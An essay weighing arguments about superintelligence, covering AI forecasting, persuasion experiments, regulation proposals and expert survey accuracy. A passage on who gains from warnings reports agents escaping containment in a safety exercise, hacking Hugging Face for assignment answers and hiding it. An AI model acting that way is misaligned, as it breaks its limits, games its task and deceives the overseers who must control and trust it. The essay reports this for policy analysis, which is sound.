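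*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best people at forecasting. Daniel Reeves, whose views the post discusses, is more doubtful. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% when predicting sports results and box-office revenue. The post replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, and that professional forecasters already beat guesswork by much more in geopolitics. Even so, its rough estimates of what perfect AI could add are modest. If a market gave an event a 50% chance and the event then happened, the AI would on average have given it 54% to 62%. An improvement of that size would still be valuable to a government or an investor.

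Even if AI never became more accurate than people at forecasting, it could still far exceed them in speed, which would fit Bostrom's idea of speed superintelligence. When Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether colds would become half as common by 2040, it took five minutes and $8 to give a 7% chance. A human superforecaster said 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

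### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". This prediction matters more to the argument about power, because a system that could reliably persuade people in this way would not need anyone to give it authority.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came fairly close to testing it in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers, while either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes the wrong one. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. The model was more persuasive than the humans for both right and wrong answers, and quiz-takers it steered towards wrong answers earned less.

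They had, in a small way, acted against their own interests. But the human persuaders were untrained, the sums were small, and people who are unsure of an answer may reasonably defer to someone who sounds informed. Talking someone into giving up their savings is much harder. The experiment is some evidence against the prediction but does not refute it, and it used a model far weaker than those of late 2026. A fair test would compare a current model with experienced negotiators or salespeople and put more money at stake.

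### Which objections count against the concept

Only the objection that intelligence has many dimensions is about the concept itself. It rules out ranking every mind on a single scale, and it makes "smarter than people" a poor description of a system that is better than people at some things and worse at others. Bostrom's definition is still coherent, though borderline cases are unclear.

A more serious problem for Good's definition is that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. People already do some intellectual tasks perfectly, so no machine could far surpass them at *all* intellectual activities. Bostrom's definition allows for some such tasks because it says "virtually all". If people were close to the ceiling in most fields that matter, his definition would still be coherent, but nothing could meet it. Results in mathematics from 2026 suggest that people were far below the ceiling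 in at least that important field. Whether they are close to it in political forecasting is still an open question.

Chollet's argument gives reason to doubt that one isolated system could cause a sudden intelligence explosion, and so that superintelligence will arrive soon by that route. The distinction between capability and power and the limits on prediction are both reasons not to assume that a superintelligence would be all-powerful. Dettmers's argument from physics is about whether anyone could build such a machine at a bearable cost, a question that makes sense only if the idea of superintelligence is coherent.

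## Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from what matters

Even if superintelligence is a coherent idea, discussing it could be a bad use of people's time. Critics who call this discussion a distraction make at least four claims: that it draws public attention away from the harms AI does now, serves the companies selling AI, gives researchers the wrong goal, and leads to bad laws. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, warnings about superintelligence might make AI companies richer without changing what the public worries about.

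### Public attention

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that fears about safety "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, as they seem to about once a year. Sinha argues that words such as "superintelligent" misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking. President Trump had just told the United Nations that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win outright. Sinha objects to this kind of hype as much as to predictions of doom. The speech shows that the word can encourage countries to race for the technology as easily as it can encourage caution.

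Researchers have tested whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about present problems, such as bias, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

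The sample was large enough to make this result informative. If each experiment had four equal groups, each group had about 900 people, and a comparison of two groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting a small drop in concern, of 0.13 standard deviations. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the finding as an example of a general rule. The post points out that Hoes had dismissed existential risk as "sci-fi doom", so she was unlikely to be looking for a result that would please people who worry about it. One plausible reason for the rule is that someone who learns that a company can't control its chatbot has grounds to worry about both bad medical advice today and worse failures later.

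But a person answering a survey can be very worried about everything, whereas a legislative committee has a limited number of days for hearings. A foundation with $10 million that spends $6 million on controlling superintelligence has $4 million left for everything else, unless the subject also attracts new donors. The experiments can't show how legislators and funders make such choices. They also measured how people respond to an assigned headline, while part of Sinha's complaint is about which headlines people see.

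Two U.S. Senate bills from Bernie Sanders offer conflicting evidence on whether talk of superintelligence distracts from ordinary harms. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that law would have to protect working families, privacy and civil rights as well as "the future of humanity". In this case, fear of superintelligence helped make the case for dealing with ordinary harms. But the published summary of Sanders's September bill, which would ban superintelligence, has no specific provisions on jobs, privacy or discrimination.

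### Who gains from the warnings

An op-ed in Undark asks why the people who build AI and profit from it are leading the warnings about it. One answer it offers is that pointing to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harms their products already cause.

That answer has become less convincing, partly because the threat is less hypothetical. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. These agents were not superintelligent and did little damage. But the incident was a present harm of the kind that people who worry about superintelligence had warned of, so it is hard to call attention to it a distraction from either concern.

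Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

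Amodei has also accepted some constraints on Anthropic. The company gave outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that it will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't think the delays would hurt the company much.

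Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, even if his concern is genuine. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

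David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar" and still an adviser, makes the charge from the other side of politics. He told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Sacks would rather rely on product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, than on a system of government approvals (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). When Amodei published a second plan in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

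Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often in ways that keep out competitors. Suppose audits and testing cost every AI developer $50 million a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, so the yearly cost would be less than 0.3% of that quarter's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $200 million would spend a quarter of its revenue on compliance. Exempting small developers would remove most of the large companies' advantage.

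It is harder to tell who would gain from a speed limit. A compulsory wait before a new model can help build its successor would most hurt the company whose models are most useful for that work, which may well be Anthropic. But if all the leading companies had to wait, the leader could also stay ahead more easily.

Under Sacks's alternative, liability would be a weak deterrent against the disasters Amodei describes, because no company could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One company can slow down by itself, but Amodei says some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

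The charge of self-interest is a good reason not to let AI companies write the rules, but not a good reason to dismiss the danger, because some of the people who take it most seriously want much harsher measures than the companies do. Sanders calls the companies' owners "AI oligarchs", and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants research and development to pause as soon as possible.

### AGI as a research goal

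LeCun and his co-authors want to replace AGI with another single target for the field. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues against having any single target. The paper is about AGI, but it says there is the same kind of disagreement about "superintelligence".

They argue that the term makes people sound as if they share a goal when they don't. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work it can do. Yet reporting in December 2024 suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement defining AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A researcher could work towards either goal and call it AGI.

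Goals can also become popular because they bring researchers attention and money. Top benchmark scores bring both, even when they are a poor guide to how a system works in practice. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of Chollet's ARC tests, which he intended partly to broaden the field, because media attention turned them into another leaderboard.

They call another problem "generality debt", after the technical debt programmers build up when they postpone difficult repairs. Developers who promise a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. An engineer can test a medical alarm under the conditions in which a hospital will use it, but a system meant for every environment has no normal operating conditions. The cost of training such systems also leaves universities and most of the public with little say in what companies build.

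They propose many specific goals, chosen with more help from other disciplines and from the people AI affects. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. They admit that a better definition of AGI might solve some of the problems they describe, but they argue that the term is now so loaded that it will add to the hype however carefully researchers define it.

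These arguments are persuasive that AGI is a muddled target, but they don't show how much harm the muddle has done. Showing that would require an estimate of what AI research would have achieved if it had spread its money and computing power more widely. The companies that openly pursue AGI also produced the mathematical results of 2026, so a vague goal can evidently lead to specific achievements. The critics could reply that these achievements came in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and that fields without such checks have been neglected. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

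### From invention to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, offers the fullest alternative to thinking about superintelligence. It separates the invention of AI methods, such as language models, from the development of products that use them. It also distinguishes adoption, one person's or company's decision to use a product, from diffusion, the spread of its use through society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades, even if invention becomes extremely fast.

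Suppose it takes two years to invent a method, three to build good products and fifteen for most organizations to reorganize around them. If AI makes invention instant, the total falls from 20 years to 18. The argument therefore doesn't depend on any of the limits to AI progress that Dettmers and Sutskever describe.

Products take time because a system that usually works isn't necessarily reliable enough to sell. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which supplied better data. But that took over two decades, because mistakes on the road can kill people. AI may also have to learn separately in each workplace, because much of the knowledge in a company is unwritten.

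Hospitals offer an example of what goes wrong when a company releases a product too early. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do because they suspect sepsis, so its predictions relied partly on what doctors already suspected.

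Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much more once they redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more autonomy.

These are good reasons to expect delay, but some are weaker than they were in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a social network's recommendation system can need around a million lines of ordinary code besides its AI model. Agents now write a lot of such code, so turning a method into a product should take less time. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes that adoption is slow. Much of the evidence for slow adoption comes from about 50 cases of institutions using AI to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit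 a crime. Courts and insurers move slowly, but an office worker can start using a chatbot without waiting for anyone to reorganize the office.

### How fast adoption has been

A study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI made an hour of work done with it about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use it for a fifth of all working hours to raise national productivity by 5%.

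National statistics still show nothing so large. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. In May, even the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, agreed that growth, unemployment and wages looked much as they would with an ordinary general-purpose technology. In November, the newsletter How to Think About Technology called the way people are adopting generative AI boring.

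Revenue growth looks much less normal. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, according to Fortune. Four such quarters would total $68 billion, which is still only about 0.2% of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and many of the customers are abroad. Growth slowed to about 47% in the latest quarter, but four more quarters at that pace would bring revenue to an annual rate of around $320 billion. If customers are getting their money's worth, a few more years of such growth should have a visible effect on productivity.

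AI adoption has been fastest where it faces the fewest obstacles. At Anthropic, AI took over most of the coding within about 16 months. Anthropic is an AI company using its own product to write software, so its experience is weak evidence about hospitals, but it shows that reorganizing work around AI doesn't have to take decades.

Productivity so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but revenue growth and the experience of software companies suggest that "decades" may be too long for some industries. This evidence does little to decide between their view and that of the AI Futures Project, which expects the largest effects only after AI has automated AI research.

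### What they changed in 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off, and saw no need to plan for a world beyond the one they described. Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. He said their framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, perhaps because AI had begun to improve itself. But he still denied that anything a company achieved in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work.

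By November the two were setting up a research organization, STABL, with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure progress towards such self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly. They think it does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Their first results support this, since expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

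They also criticize people who identify an obstacle and stop there. If AI finds new drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, they want researchers to ask how to speed up trials safely. They have never held that AI is nothing special. Even so, some critics dislike the label. The education writer Audrey Watters called a talk that month *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

### Resilience or restriction

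Narayanan and Kapoor think that fear of superintelligence leads governments towards nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. Governments can do this by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its cause.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to nonproliferation partly because it would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is difficult to make and to hide, while the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they say that the best freely available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. If restrictions delay the spread of AI by only a few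 months, governments need other defences anyway, and longer delays would require ever greater control over what people can publish and build. If a single breakthrough made training cheap, a country that relied on restrictions would have little else to protect it.

Resilience consists of many smaller measures. Security experts can use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. Automated tools already find software flaws at a scale no person could match, and they have become a standard part of defence.

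Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or redesign a factory. Their case for resilience depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They expect a rough transition and admit that the American government isn't very good at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

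Their list of policies also shows why the argument about laws can't be separated from the argument about forecasts. Most of the policies, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks, would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they also favour competition and open releases of models, which they acknowledge could make a superintelligence harder to control. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving soon could reasonably reject that part and accept the rest.

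There is more room for agreement on testing models before release. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary evaluations as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, their case against drastic measures doesn't apply to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or other harms of existing AI.

### Proposals to slow or ban superintelligence

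The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. The statement cited ordinary worries, such as people losing their economic role and civil liberties, alongside extreme ones, such as human extinction.

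Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned a similar idea into a bill, the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Companies that broke the ban could face dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

Its definition best shows how the word can lead to a bad law. According to the summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of tasks. Bostrom's definition required a system to greatly exceed people in virtually everything. Today's leading models already match good human performance in mathematics, programming and forecasting, which many people would call a broad range, so the ban might cover products already on sale. Better drafting could fix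 this. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason.

Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also addresses AI that builds AI. It proposes a speed limit on AI improving itself, along with laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the overall pace of development. Parekh says the legal waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, far longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. A legislator could write such a rule without defining superintelligence. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

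In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the essay he is responding to is a step in the right direction but far too little. He expects making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause and then try hard to negotiate an agreement with China.

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is hard to explain as marketing for American AI companies,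 though the party may have its own reasons for publishing it, such as building support for its planned domestic AI laws. It also slightly improves the prospects of Lifland's proposal, but it doesn't commit the Chinese government to slowing down.

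## How far experts disagree, and whose forecasts have held up

Whether the benefits of a long pause outweigh its drawbacks depends partly on how soon superintelligence might arrive. People such as Dettmers, Sutskever and Lifland are well known because they hold definite views on that. Most experts hold vaguer views, which researchers have to learn through surveys.

### One survey, several dates

In October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered what was probably the largest survey of the field up to then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

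In the survey, 1,714 of them estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 people who answered the same question about every *occupation* gave a combined forecast that reached 50% only in 2116.

Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the two forecast dates are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupations question had also just made forecasts for four jobs, including surgeon, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgery may remind people of difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind.

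A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Participants who were asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task gave a combined answer 17 years away. Those who were asked for the probability by certain fixed years gave answers that implied a wait of 34 years. A journalist could therefore have used the same survey to report that researchers expected machines to match people in 2040, 2047, 2057 or 2116.

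The forecast date for all tasks also barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

### A panel that can be marked

Vague questions also make it hard to tell afterwards who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) partly to solve this problem. It began its surveys in June 2025 and published the first results that November. The institute specifies in advance how it will decide the answer to each question, and panellists earn more if their forecasts are accurate (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

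The panel had 339 experts. According to the institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. For comparison, the institute also asked 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030 and score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. The public's medians were 10% and 50%. But the experts disagreed widely among themselves. The median expert saw a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

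A panellist's profession explained very little of this disagreement. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups and found statistically significant differences in 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic. However, only 20 of the industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies, which is too few to show whether the people closest to the most advanced models think differently.

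Fewer than one in ten of the people on the researchers' lists took part. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the lists, and the main results barely changed. Reweighting can correct for things like a person's field, but not for the chance that people with strong views on AI may have been more likely to accept the invitation.

### Disagreement and doubt

Experts can be far apart because each is sure of a different answer, or they can all be unsure. To separate the two, the institute asked for a range as well as a best guess on many questions. The total variation then splits into two parts:

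$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of each person's own variance} + \text{variance of the best guesses}$$

Suppose Ana and Ben are forecasting the share of working hours that AI will assist with in 2030. Ana's best guess is 12% and Ben's is 24%, each with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Ana therefore thinks anything from 6% to 18% is quite likely. The variance of each forecast is $6^2 = 36$. Both best guesses are 6 points from their average of 18%, so the variance between them is also 36. The total variance is 72, half from each forecaster's own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. If both had been much more certain, with standard deviations of 2 points, disagreement would have made up 90% of the total.

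LEAP's experts were very similar to Ana and Ben. Across all the questions that let experts answer with a range, 49% of the variation was within individual forecasts and 51% was between experts.

So the picture of two confident camps is at most half right. If Ana and Ben both settled on a best guess of 18%, the overall standard deviation would fall only from 8.5 points to 6. Even complete agreement on a best guess would leave most of the spread, because the typical expert admits to not knowing what will happen. But the split between disagreement and individual uncertainty is an average over many questions, and either part could be much larger on any one of them.

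### What 23% meant

The result that many readers cared about most was wrong when the institute first published it. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. According to the first version of the paper, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to this scenario.

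The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The institute asked this way because no official record will show which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count votes and pay people for accurate predictions. But a vote share can't be turned into a probability without knowing what else the expert believes.

For example, suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody will if it doesn't, so she expects a share of $0.25 \times 0.9$, or 22.5%. Another expert gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. He also thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, but he thinks 15% will choose it even if it doesn't. He expects a share of $0.10 \times 0.9 + 0.90 \times 0.15$, which is also 22.5%. Some panellists may have misread the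 question and given the probability of rapid progress instead, and nobody can now tell which ones did.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, including the pseudonymous blogger titotal, pointed out the mistake. The institute then corrected the paper and the launch post, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The same correction applies to the 28% that the first version gave as the chance of slow progress.

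The institute had also used these figures to show that its experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. That conclusion still holds because other answers support it.

### How the panel has moved

The institute repeated one of its first questions in its eighth survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Respondents rated how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

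The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took both surveys. Over nine months in which AI improved quickly, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, but 11% lowered theirs by that much.

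The eighth survey also asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

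These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%, not 50%, and it passes 50% only in about 2057. The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, not how far apart the experts are.

The 2023 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 to a harder milestone, which also covered physical tasks and required machines to be cheaper than people. Nearly three years later, after rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a later date for an easier milestone. This may be partly because the two groups contain different kinds of expert, or because LEAP required a commercial product and the panel's agreement. Given the effect of a change of wording in 2023, it would be a mistake to read the two dates as a trend.

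In this survey, the institute also asked what might enable or block AGI by 2040, but its published highlights don't include the answers. Its next two surveys were *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on dangers such as catastrophes and cybercrime, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the possible benefits.

An AI model nearly reached one of the eighth survey's year-end forecasts before the survey closed. When the survey opened, the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, at 3.1 hours.

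### The 2022 tournament

The longest test of AI forecasts against events comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war to make forecasts and try to persuade each other. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

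Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
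| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A simple way to compare the groups is to divide the experts' probability for each outcome by the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so if the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But they were far from independent, because better language models drove all four. If the four count as a single event, the ratio is a little under 3 to 1, which still favours the experts but leaves much more room for luck.

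The same institute's results on climate technology are another reason for caution, because both groups expected too much progress, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

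Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the extended trend. The rules benefited from questions about things that change slowly or rarely happen. Still, anyone who forecasts a sharp break from a trend, whether a plateau or an explosion, should have a specific reason for it.

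### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd, a writer who follows AI forecasting and joined LEAP in August 2025, scored a more recent set of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts behind this conclusion, together with LEAP's median for FrontierMath.

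| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | LEAP's median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached by spring 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
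| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

All the errors were underestimates, but their sizes differ enormously. The mathematicians' prizes came within AI's reach nearly three decades earlier than forecast. The experts' FrontierMath forecast was at least four years too slow, and the revenue forecast was about half a year too slow. The forecast for AI's use at work was less than two percentage points too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. So people have underestimated what AI can do much more than how quickly it changes the economy, which is roughly the distinction Narayanan and Kapoor insist on.

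Todd made some of the same mistakes. He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. He gives two main reasons for his benchmark errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster may expect another couple of points, but the score may well double again to 8%, and then to 16%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

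His verdict on company leaders is somewhat generous. He suggests that when they predicted something in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18. Taking up to three times as long as predicted is more than a slight delay, though it is a smaller error than the experts made on FrontierMath. His range also doesn't fit every leader. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In November 2026 the leading models still fell short of ordinary staff standards at Epoch AI. Dario Amodei predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, which leaves another year for his prediction to come true.

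### Which questions people chose

Forecasters also did better on some other questions from the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of forecasts for that year's benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were fairly close, except on a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the same people underestimated the AI companies' total revenue by about half. "Almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong for one-year forecasts, at least on benchmarks.

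Todd's list is mostly about mathematics, programming and revenue, where 2026 was an exceptional year. Survey designers also tend to pick tests that current models fail, since forecasting a test that models already pass teaches little. Scores on those tests have the most room to rise. A list about driverless cars, household robots and new medicines might have shown smaller errors, or errors in the other direction.

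Eighteen months is also a short period, and the results are connected. If reinforcement learning kept working surprisingly well, that alone would raise a model's scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen its time horizon and bring in more customers. Forecasters would therefore look right or wrong on nearly every line of the table depending on whether they expected this. Those who expected reinforcement learning to stop working in 2025 would look wrong even if they had good reasons.

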